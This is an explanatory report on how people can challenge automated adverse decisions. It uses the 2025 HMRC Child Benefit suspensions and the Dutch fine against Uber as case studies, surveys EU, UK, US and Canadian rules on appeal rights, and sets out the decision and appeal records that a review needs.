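# Appeals and break-glass exceptions for automated decisions

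## How an automated decision becomes impossible to challenge

Public agencies, insurers, banks and online platforms now use software to refuse benefits, deny medical cover, block payments and suspend accounts. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that the software's output largely settles even though a member of staff signs it off. An adverse decision refuses, removes or restricts something the person wants. Some adverse decisions are wrong, and organisations can catch these through appeals by the people affected, emergency exceptions that staff grant on the spot, and regular reviews of many cases together. All three need preparation, because a challenge depends on records and powers that nobody can create once the dispute has begun.

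### The Child Benefit suspensions of 2025

In September 2025 Jessica Paine, a university lecturer on the Isle of Wight, received a letter from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which had stopped her Child Benefit. HMRC "had information" that she had left the UK in March 2024, and it gave her one month to prove otherwise. Paine had planned a work trip to Mexico, but it did not go ahead and she never checked in for the flight. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, from the investigative news site The Detail, reports her case.

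Paine tried the Home Office, the ministry that had supplied the travel data, but could not reach a person there. She rang HMRC about the three times she had been in and out of the country that year, and staff told her they did not have that information. She eventually sent printouts of her bank statements and her medical records, which she considered a breach of her privacy. HMRC later began checking suspended claimants against payroll records, but this did not help Paine, who is self-employed. The Detail did not report whether her payments resumed.

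*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains how such cases arose. The Home Office compared airline passenger information with Child Benefit records and flagged claimants who seemed to have been abroad for a long time. Airlines collect this information before departure, so it includes people who cancel or miss their flight. People who flew out and came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border could also look as if they had never returned.

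HMRC knew that the data alone could not establish residence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence of a UK job in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll system, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, so it moved the check, which it judged too complicated for them, to the end of the process. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, and in each one it suspended payment when it sent the letter.

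By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of those claimants as eligible and 38% as ineligible. During the affair a spokesperson had told The Detail that HMRC was "confident that the majority of suspensions are accurate". The 59% may be too high, because HMRC had by then let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. Still, at least 15% of those confirmations would have to be wrong for most of the suspensions to have been accurate.

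HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments by hand and weighed the evidence afterwards. That is a fair description of the final decisions on evidence, but not of the suspensions. The checks that remained at the start removed claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit, were already under enquiry or worked abroad for the Crown. None of these checks tested whether an ordinary claimant had really left the country, so the match largely determined whether payments were suspended.

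The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. Where staff rely heavily on those recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly.

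### Where a challenge breaks down

People can contest a decision only if they know about it, and the EDPS points out that they are not always aware that a system has made a decision about them. Paine did receive a letter, but it came with the suspension, so she could not correct the mistake before she lost money. The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry page, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), says HMRC acted "without notifying people first". When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments.

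Telling people about a decision is of little use without giving the reasons for it. HMRC gave Paine a conclusion and a date, but not the fact she needed to rebut them, which was that they rested on information collected before departure. Sharna Vincent, whose family had called off a holiday in Portugal because of a serious illness, told The Detail that it was like having to prove she was not the tooth fairy.

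An accurate explanation would have solved only part of the problem. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that explaining a decision and contesting it are separate tasks. An explanation describes how the system reached its output, while contesting the decision means checking whether the organisation followed the rules that applied to it. HMRC could have truthfully told Paine that the data showed an outbound flight and no return, even though she was in England.

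To settle a challenge, someone has to reconstruct the decision. According to Aler Tubella and colleagues, this requires the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time, and the version of the system then in use. These belong in the decision record that an organisation stores when it decides, along with the rule or threshold, the output, the reasons and any human involvement.

When the rollout began, HMRC did not know how far back its own search went. The pilot had searched for absences over the previous 12 months, but the rollout searched over five years, a change HMRC had not planned and discovered only later. Staff looking into early complaints could therefore have assumed the wrong period. The longer period also made the match more likely to catch claims for children born after the supposed absence.

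When the organisation's records are incomplete, the claimant has to supply the evidence. Citizens Advice's *Challenging a Child Benefit decision* suggests that people who told HMRC about a change of circumstances send a screenshot from their online account, or a copy of their letter with proof of postage if they have it. Few people keep proof of postage unless they expect a dispute.

People may also be unable to find anyone who can change the result. In Paine's case, the Home Office held the travel data and HMRC controlled the payment, and she found nobody who could deal with both. Vincent told the helpline that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, but found that "they weren't interested". Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee who had spent five days in Vienna with his family, described a similar experience in The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families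 impacted across the UK*. His payroll record would have shown that he was living in the UK, but HMRC wanted him to complete a 70-question form.

Some reviewers have no authority. In an example from the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change how the exams regulator Ofqual applied its algorithm for standardising school grades in 2020. Other reviewers have authority but do not use it, either because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without testing it enough.

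A correct answer can also come too late. James Willis, an engineer from Devon, lost the payments for his two-year-old son after a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. The Detail reported that HMRC told him reinstatement could take up to ten weeks after his documents arrived. Across the whole rollout, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by the end of December. The remaining 7%, nearly 1,000 families, were still waiting two months after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but families had to manage without the money while they waited.

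The usual protection against such delay is a service level, a measurable promise such as deciding 95% of appeals within 14 days. HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for reinstating payments, so it had no basis for checking a promise like that.

### Appeals, exceptions and review loops

An appeal is a request by the affected person, or someone acting for them, that the organisation review a decision and change it. The organisation reviews the decision before making any change, and keeps an appeal record of the grounds, any new evidence, the reviewer, the outcome, the reasons, the dates and the cause of any error.

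HMRC did have an appeal route, which began with a request for a Mandatory Reconsideration. In the process the National Audit Office describes, claimants reached that stage after HMRC had ended their entitlement. While their payments were only suspended, they answered the enquiry and waited.

An override is any departure by staff from a system's output in a single case. A break-glass exception is an emergency override that takes effect at once, is limited in scope and time, and is always reviewed afterwards. An exception token carries it through the computer system. The token is a machine-readable permit that records who issued the exception, for which case, why, for what action and until when. With the power to make such an exception, the person who took Willis's call could have looked for him in HMRC's employment records and restored his payments that day, for perhaps eight weeks, while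 he collected his papers.

A review loop is a repeated check of appeals, exceptions and audit samples across many cases. It must lead to a change when a figure passes a set threshold. The audit samples come from a random audit, in which the organisation picks decisions at random and reviews them afresh, whether or not anyone complained.

| | Appeal | Break-glass exception | Review loop |
|---|---|---|---|
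| Who starts it | The affected person, or someone acting for them | A member of staff | The organisation, at set intervals |
| What it examines | One decision | One urgent case | Many decisions together |
| When it changes something | After the examination | At once, with the examination afterwards | When a figure passes its threshold |
| Main failure it addresses | No reasons, no usable record, no reviewer with power | An answer that comes too late | Errors that recur, or that nobody reports |

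HMRC was counting calls from claimants, though it had no direct targets for their experience. Its own figures show that calls rose to 13% of active enquiries in the week beginning 29 September 2025, from 8% the week before. HMRC kept opening enquiries for another four weeks and suspended about 14,200 more claimants, some 60% of the total. If it had committed to stop and investigate when calls reached 12%, most of those suspensions would probably not have happened when they did.

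The right threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded the scheme. It also monitored complaints, which did not rise. But that figure covered all 6.9 million Child Benefit families, so a problem affecting 24,000 of them could easily go unnoticed.

HMRC's eventual repair also shows why a review of many cases cannot replace an appeal. After bringing back a simplified payroll check, HMRC automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. This was quick and spared those families the form. But the check could not help Paine, who needed someone to read her evidence because the fact that mattered in her case was not in any payroll record.

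A break-glass exception would not have been enough for her either. It would have kept her payments going for a few weeks, but only if a member of staff had seen the urgency, and it would not have settled whether she was entitled to them. Appeals depend instead on claimants, who must know about the decision and have the time and confidence to fight it. HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply, and in the figures a parent who gave up looks much the same as one who had emigrated. Auditors can tell them apart by investigating a random sample of cases.

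The three mechanisms come from different fields. Appeals belong to administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the American branch from 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Because courts and legislators could not easily follow what such experts did, legal rules divided authority among agencies and their overseers, and required agencies to give reasons for their decisions based on a record and to disclose the information needed for review.

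Caputo also describes how procedures accumulate until the administration is slow and hard to understand. One American agency, for example, took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard. Adding a layer of review to an automated system is likely to make it somewhat slower and harder to understand too.

Break-glass access comes from computer security and hospital records, where a doctor may need to open a file at once and justify it later. Service levels come from IT service management. No established standard combines these elements, so an organisation that wants all of them must combine them itself, within any legal duties that apply to its decisions.

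### An invented agency

Real agencies rarely know how many of their decisions are wrong, which makes it hard to see how the mechanisms fit together, so this example uses an invented agency. Its system decides 50,000 claims a month and blocks 4,000 of them, 600 of them wrongly.

The error rate is the share of all adverse decisions, appealed or not, that were wrong. Here it is 600 out of 4,000, or 15%. The agency's own managers would not know this figure, and could estimate it only by auditing a random sample of decisions.

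People file 290 appeals a month, so the appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, is a little over 7%. The reviewers' decisions on these appeals give the overturn rate, which is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer wholly or partly reverses the original decision. The overturn rate is not a reliable estimate of the system's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people whom the system blocks.

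Staff also grant 40 break-glass exceptions a month. Even if every appeal and exception concerned a different wrongly blocked claim and ended in the claimant's favour, that would resolve only 330 of the 600 errors. The other 270 claimants would remain blocked, and more would join them every month until somebody corrected the system.

The agency's four reviewers each work 120 hours a month, for a total of 480. An appeal takes an hour and a half, so the 290 appeals take 435 hours and leave 45 for reviewing exceptions, auditing random cases and everything else. If all 600 wrongly blocked claimants appealed, their cases alone would take 900 hours.

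## Which decisions must be open to appeal

An organisation has to settle which decisions people can appeal before it builds an appeal process. A narrow rule covers only decisions that software makes alone, while a broad rule also covers decisions that a staff member signs if the software's output materially influenced the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the narrow rule, but several newer laws use the broad one.

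If HMRC was right that its staff made the decisions to suspend Child Benefit, a right of appeal limited to solely automated decisions would not have covered Jessica Paine, but a broader one would have.

Other laws may let people appeal a decision whether a clerk or a computer made it. Child Benefit claimants, for example, can ask for Mandatory Reconsideration. The scope of the rules on automated decisions matters most where no other law provides an appeal, which is often the case for decisions by online platforms and lenders, and for temporary measures such as suspensions.

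### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or cutting off someone's income is significant enough, while choosing which advertisement to show them usually is not. Article 22 can also apply to software that doesn't count as artificial intelligence, such as a program that blocks every account below a fixed customer rating.

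Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the contract and consent exceptions expressly require a chance to contest the decision with a human being. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Outside these three exceptions, the decision is unlawful even if the organisation offers an appeal.

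The word "solely" allows an organisation to have an employee confirm each result and then argue that a person made the decision, so Article 22 does not apply. An employee who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is rarely enough time to read a file.

Dutch courts have disagreed about such a step. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's dismissals of drivers for fraud were not solely automated, because it accepted that a team of Uber employees in Kraków had reviewed the drivers' accounts first. In 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed most of that ruling because Uber had not shown that the employees' review was much more than symbolic. Uber then failed to give the drivers the information it owed them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) records that a court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000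 for each further day of delay.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, the banks, made the decisions.

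The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

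After the judgment, a credit agency's scores can fall under Article 22 even when a bank clerk makes the final decision. The court did not say how heavily the bank must rely on the score, and it was considering a score that passed from one organisation to another. Its concern about people avoiding Article 22 also applies when a company calculates a score and has its own staff approve the result, but the judgment does not settle that case. Such a company would be wise to count how often its staff depart from the score, because if they almost never do, it would be hard to argue that they decide anything.

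Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to several kinds of scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a marketing trade press article, lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit scores and a November 2025 German order requiring SCHUFA to explain individual calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

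UK law addresses human review that is only a formality. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in its AI guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. A decision therefore still counts as solely automated if an employee only clicks to confirm it.

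The UK has become more permissive than the EU in another respect. Mills & Reeve explain that organisations may now make automated decisions on the basis of their legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law now prohibits fewer of these decisions in advance, so people depend more on being able to challenge them afterwards.

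### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824.99 million for decisions its software made about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

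Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and temporarily deactivated accounts it flagged for possible fraud. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this could happen when the system determined that a driver had taken a detour to inflate the fare or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it. A low rating could also lead to temporary deactivation, and the Dutch regulator found that a persistently low rating led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

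The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how those decisions worked. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Because there was no human step to assess, the authority did not need the reasoning in SCHUFA. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has since stopped the infringements.

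Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It told Reuters that its policies included human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without a human review. It contradicts the authority on low ratings, saying that it has never automated permanent deactivations. It considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

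If Uber can prove that a person made each permanent deactivation, which a court can check against Uber's records, the most serious part of the case would fail. The ways to dispute a suspension help Uber's defence less, because drivers could use them only after losing access, and the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first. A later review would matter more if Uber could rely on one of the exceptions, for instance by showing that the automation was necessary for its contract with drivers.

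The figure of 126 covers only one year and one ground for deactivation. It excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. A small number would still be a reason to reduce the fine, since regulators consider how many people were affected. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum. It also reports that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far has been annulled or is under challenge.

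In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

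The member states seem to have had doubts as well. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) includes no change to Article 22 in its summary of the GDPR amendments. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament could still take up the Commission's version, but Article 22 applies as it stands until a new law passes.

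### Rules with a broader scope

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a platform's decisions to remove content, reduce its visibility, stop payments or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. Users do not have to show that software made the decision. Article 17 requires the platform to give reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Article 20 gives users six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Small platforms are generally exempt from Article 20. Article 21 also lets users go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

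The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through platforms. It covers systems that support decisions as well as those that take them, so it still applies when a human signs off. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and can then ask for a review. Had these rules applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022, they would have prohibited even a brief automated suspension. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

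The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part, but it offers less to someone who wants a decision changed. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them, but it doesn't give anyone the right to a review of their own case. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't create a right of appeal, though the explanation may help with an appeal under another law.

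Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a summary for company lawyers, explains that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for these uses, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not obviously apply to Article 86, which is in another chapter, but the right in that article depends on the same high-risk category, so relying on it earlier would be difficult. Even after that date, a customer whose bank wrongly blocks a payment may have no right to an explanation under the Act, because the entry on credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

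California's privacy regulations are closer to the narrow rule. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. A decision involving an employee is exempt only if the employee understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

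Where the rules apply, people can usually opt out of the automated process. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it provides a qualifying appeal to a human reviewer. Legal 500 also notes separate, narrower exceptions for some hiring and employment decisions. The appeal will probably be cheaper for most businesses, because only people with an adverse decision have a reason to use it. But it protects people less in one respect, because they can appeal only after a wrong decision has harmed them, whereas opting out can prevent that decision.

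Colorado chose the broad rule in SB 26-189, which was signed in May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions. After an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the technology's role in plain language. The person may ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Organisations may well cite that phrase when appeals become expensive.

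Colorado's attorney general cannot currently enforce the law. On 27 April 2026, after the US Department of Justice had joined a lawsuit against the state's earlier AI law, a federal court issued an order that also covers its replacement. The order bars enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must make that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, which the state was still drafting in the autumn. According to Legal 500, the order does not invalidate the law, so companies still have to comply from January. But the attorney general apparently cannot pursue violations that occur before the order ends, even after it has ended.

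The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects their rights or safety. This applies even if a human oversees the decision, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not separately require agencies to tell each person that AI was involved, and it creates no right that a person could enforce in court.

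Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs most federal departments, covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Departments must tell people about the system and how to challenge a decision. They must also rate each system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest levels a human has to make the final decision.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Decisions covered | Notice | Human review | Deadline | Remedy |
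|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: in force, amendment pending | Solely automated, with a legal or similarly significant effect | That automation is used, its logic and likely consequences | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | One month, extendable by two | Contest the decision; complain to the regulator; go to court |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: in force | Same effects, without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | On request | One month, extendable by two | Contest the decision; complain to the ICO; go to court |
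| AI Act Articles 14 and 86: main duties from December 2027 | Based on a listed high-risk system | That the organisation uses the system | Oversight of the system, not a review of each case | None fixed | Explanation; complaint to an authority |
| Digital Services Act Articles 17, 20 and 21: in force | Restrictions on content, payments and accounts, automated or not | Reasons, including any use of automation | Staff must supervise complaint decisions | None fixed for the platform; normally 90 days for a settlement body | Reversal; non-binding settlement; court |
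| Platform Work Directive: national laws due 2 December 2026 | Taken or supported by automated systems | Written reasons by the day a restriction takes effect | Before a suspension or termination, and again on request | Two weeks | Correction or compensation |
| California regulations: existing uses comply by 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions without qualifying human involvement | Before use | Appeal, if offered instead of an opt-out | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | Opt-out or appeal |
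| Colorado SB 26-189: from 1 January 2027, enforcement limited | Consequential decisions that technology materially influences | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Where commercially reasonable | None fixed for the review | Data correction; reconsideration |
| US memorandum M-25-21: in force for federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | No separate duty | Where appropriate | "Timely" | Appeal within the agency |
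| Canada's directive: in force for federal departments | Administrative decisions that a system makes or supports | Before the decision | Human makes the final decision at the two highest levels | None fixed | Existing routes of challenge |

### The case for a narrow scope and for a broad one

The main argument for allowing appeals of only some decisions is that reviewers' time is limited. The invented agency blocks 4,000 claims a month, and about 7% of those affected appeal. Suppose software alone makes 1,000 of these decisions and staff sign the other 3,000. If only the decisions made by software alone can be appealed, the agency can expect about 73 appeals a month, which take reviewers 110 hours. If all 4,000 can be appealed, it can expect 290 appeals, which take 435 hours.

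If the agency's error rate of 15% applies equally to both groups, however, staff signed 450 of its 600 wrong decisions, and a narrow rule would leave all 450 people without an appeal. The rule would be justified if staff had already corrected most of the errors before signing. The agency should check this by auditing a random sample from each group before it excludes anyone.

A broad right of appeal still lets software decide at once, because staff review only the cases that people challenge. Public bodies make many decisions that hardly anyone disputes, and requiring human involvement in all of them would cause long delays. In advice on the automated handling of tax returns, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) called automated decisions indispensable to public bodies in practice, though it also warned of great risks.

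Fraud is a harder case because if a bank warns a suspected fraudster before blocking an account, the money may be gone, and detailed reasons can teach others how to avoid detection. These are good grounds for acting before a review and withholding some details, but not for refusing a review altogether, because an honest customer's behavior can look just like fraud. For example, Uber's software treated certain detours as a sign of fraud, but a driver may also take a detour because a road is closed.

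The strongest argument for a broad scope is that affected people cannot see how the organisation made the decision. Under a narrow rule, someone refused a loan may first have to establish whether an employee considered the application, which only the lender knows. A survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. A right that also depends on hidden facts is likely to help even fewer people.

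A narrow rule also encourages token human involvement, because an organisation may escape the duty to offer a way to contest its automated decisions by paying somebody to approve them. SCHUFA and the UK's test of meaningful involvement make that harder, but they leave people arguing about how much an employee did instead of whether the decision was right.

Broad rules also leave it unclear which decisions they cover. A calculator, a search tool and a fraud score all influence decisions, and the word "materially" does not settle which of them count. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by basing the right to complain on the consequence, so a user who loses an account can complain whatever the cause. An organisation designing its own process can likewise open every significant adverse decision to appeal. It still needs to know how much software influenced each decision, because this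 helps it find the cause of an error, but the person appealing does not have to prove that influence.

### Grading decisions by harm and reversibility

All significant decisions should be open to appeal, but they can be handled differently. Canada's impact levels offer a starting point, because they rise with the seriousness of a decision's effects, how long these last and how hard they are to reverse. In appeals, a person should likewise examine the case earlier when a wrong decision would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

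Software can decide alone when the harm is small and reversing the decision fully repairs it. If a platform hides a comment by mistake, a short notice and a simple appeal are enough. If the harm is small but permanent, such as missing a discount that has since expired, the appeals process should allow compensation of equal value.

Where the harm is serious but mostly reversible, software may impose a temporary measure, such as a bank's hold on a suspicious payment, if waiting would create a real risk. The person affected should receive reasons at once and be able to reach a reviewer who can lift the measure. It should expire on a set date unless someone has examined the evidence and renewed it.

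When a decision could cause serious harm that can't be fully undone, a person should make it before the system acts. This applies to refusing urgent medical treatment or permanently closing an account someone earns a living from. The person affected still needs a way to appeal, because human reviewers also make mistakes.

Organisations tend to overestimate how reversible their decisions are because they look at their own accounts. Paying withheld Child Benefit late, for instance, does not undo the rent arrears or borrowing that built up in the meantime. A decision's grade should therefore reflect its effect on someone without savings, and should rise the longer the decision stands. A hold that does little damage on the first day may be serious by the third week.

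Grading each type of decision in advance keeps the system manageable, but the grade will be wrong for some people. A blocked payment of £80 is a nuisance to most customers but an emergency for someone who needs the money for medicine that evening. The organisation should let people report such circumstances when they first make contact, and should then move their case to a higher grade without waiting for the appeal.

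Under the grading rule, a human should have decided on Uber's permanent deactivations for low ratings before they took effect. Its temporary fraud suspensions might have been acceptable if they were short and drivers could quickly reach someone able to lift them. EU law is stricter. The Dutch authority also treated the temporary suspensions as unlawful, and the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on even a one-day suspension.

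## Records and reasons that make an appeal possible

A right of appeal is little use if the reviewer cannot find out how the organisation reached its decision. The organisation therefore has to store a decision record when it makes a decision, and an appeal record when somebody challenges the result. It also has to tell the affected person enough to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile and what to include.

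### The decision record

Most computer systems log who did what and when. For a blocked claim at the invented agency, the log might list claim 20417, the scoring software's account name, and 09:14 on 3 March. This shows that the software blocked the claim, but a reviewer can't check the decision because the log leaves out the facts the software used and the rule it applied.

Security researchers have described a similar problem with AI agents, which act with permissions that people have given them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an organisation needs to know whose authority an agent was exercising, for what task, within what limits and on what evidence, as well as which credential it used. A record of a decision about a person needs at least that much detail.

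Suppose claim 20417 belongs to Leah Marsh, who earns £1,450 a month. Her employer mistakenly submitted February's payroll twice, so the agency's data shows that she earned £2,900 that month. The agency's software gives each claim a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score 70 or more, so it blocks Marsh's claim, which scores 81.

| Field | What it is for | Entry for Marsh's claim |
|---|---|---|
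| Case and time | Links the record to one decision | Claim 20417, blocked 3 March, 09:14 |
| Inputs and their sources | Lets a reviewer check the facts | Declared income £1,450 (claim form); payroll income £2,900 (employer); five months at current address (claim form) |
| System version | Lets a reviewer run the same software again | Scoring model 4.2 |
| Rule or threshold | Shows how the output led to the decision | Block at 70 or more |
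| Output | Gives a result to compare with a second run | Score 81, claim blocked |
| Reasons | Supplies the content of the letter to the claimant | Payroll income is £1,450 higher than declared income |
| Human involvement | Shows whether anyone examined the case, and what they saw | None before the block |

The agency has to save a copy of these entries when it decides, because the systems they come from keep changing. If the employer withdraws the duplicate payroll on 10 March, the live database will show £1,450. A reviewer who checks it on 20 March will find two matching incomes and no visible reason for the block.

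The software and the threshold may change too. If the agency installs version 4.3 on 12 March, running Marsh's claim through it will show how the new model treats her, but she is appealing the old model's decision. If the agency then raises the threshold to 75, a blocked claim that scored 72 will look wrongly blocked, although the software followed the rule in force at the time.

The agency can copy the inputs into each record, or keep dated versions of its databases and recover the inputs from those. A digital fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered a file, but it is not enough because it cannot reproduce a lost one. When staff correct a mistake, they should add a new entry and keep the old one, because the old value explains what happened.

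*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes that organisations be required to test a challenged decision on the version of the model that made it. If an organisation has not kept that version, there would be a presumption in favour of the person challenging the decision. This resembles a litigation rule under which a court can assume that evidence a party failed to preserve would have counted against that party. The presumption would also give organisations a reason to keep good records, because without it a missing record mostly hurts the person challenging the decision.

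### The appeal record

Marsh appeals on 9 March and encloses her payslip and a bank statement. The reviewer opens the decision record, replaces the payroll figure with £1,450 and reruns version 4.2, and the score falls to 38.

| Field | What it is for | Entry for Marsh's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | States what the reviewer has to answer | The payroll figure is twice her real income |
| New evidence | Separates what the agency had from what arrived later | February payslip; bank statement with one salary payment |
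| Reviewer | Shows who is responsible and whether they are independent | Reviewer 3, no earlier part in the case |
| Outcome | Tells other staff what to change | Fully reversed; pay the claim from 3 March |
| Reasons | Lets Marsh and any later reviewer follow the decision | Corrected score of 38 is below the threshold of 70 |
| Dates | Shows how long she waited | Received 9 March, decided 20 March, paid 23 March |
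| Cause of any error | Helps the agency find other people with the same problem | Software did not detect a duplicate payroll return |

A reviewer could easily leave out the cause, because Marsh can be paid without it. But her colleagues' February wages probably appear twice too, and some of them may have claims. If the reviewer wrote only "new evidence received", the agency might conclude that its software worked properly and that Marsh was slow to send her payslip.

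The record should also include the date of payment. An appeal that ends on 20 March does not help Marsh until the money arrives, and an agency that measures time only up to the decision will not notice if the payment is held up.

### Reviewability

A decision record can show what happened to one person but omit the cause, which may be a choice managers made months earlier. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) therefore extend record-keeping to the whole process, from the idea of buying a system to the investigation of its results. They call a process reviewable if its records let someone assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

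One approach to reviewing automated decisions comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether it would have decided the same way. It may look at whether officials ignored a relevant fact, considered an irrelevant one or relied on a mistake. A reviewer can ask much the same about an automated decision without understanding how the model works internally, by looking at which facts the designers selected, what data went in and how staff used the result.

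| Stage | Steps | Examples of what to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the organisation wanted the system, supplier contracts, risks it identified |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, how developers handled gaps, test results |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff instructions, inputs and outputs, action taken after the decision |
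| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Findings, repairs, what the organisation released and to whom |

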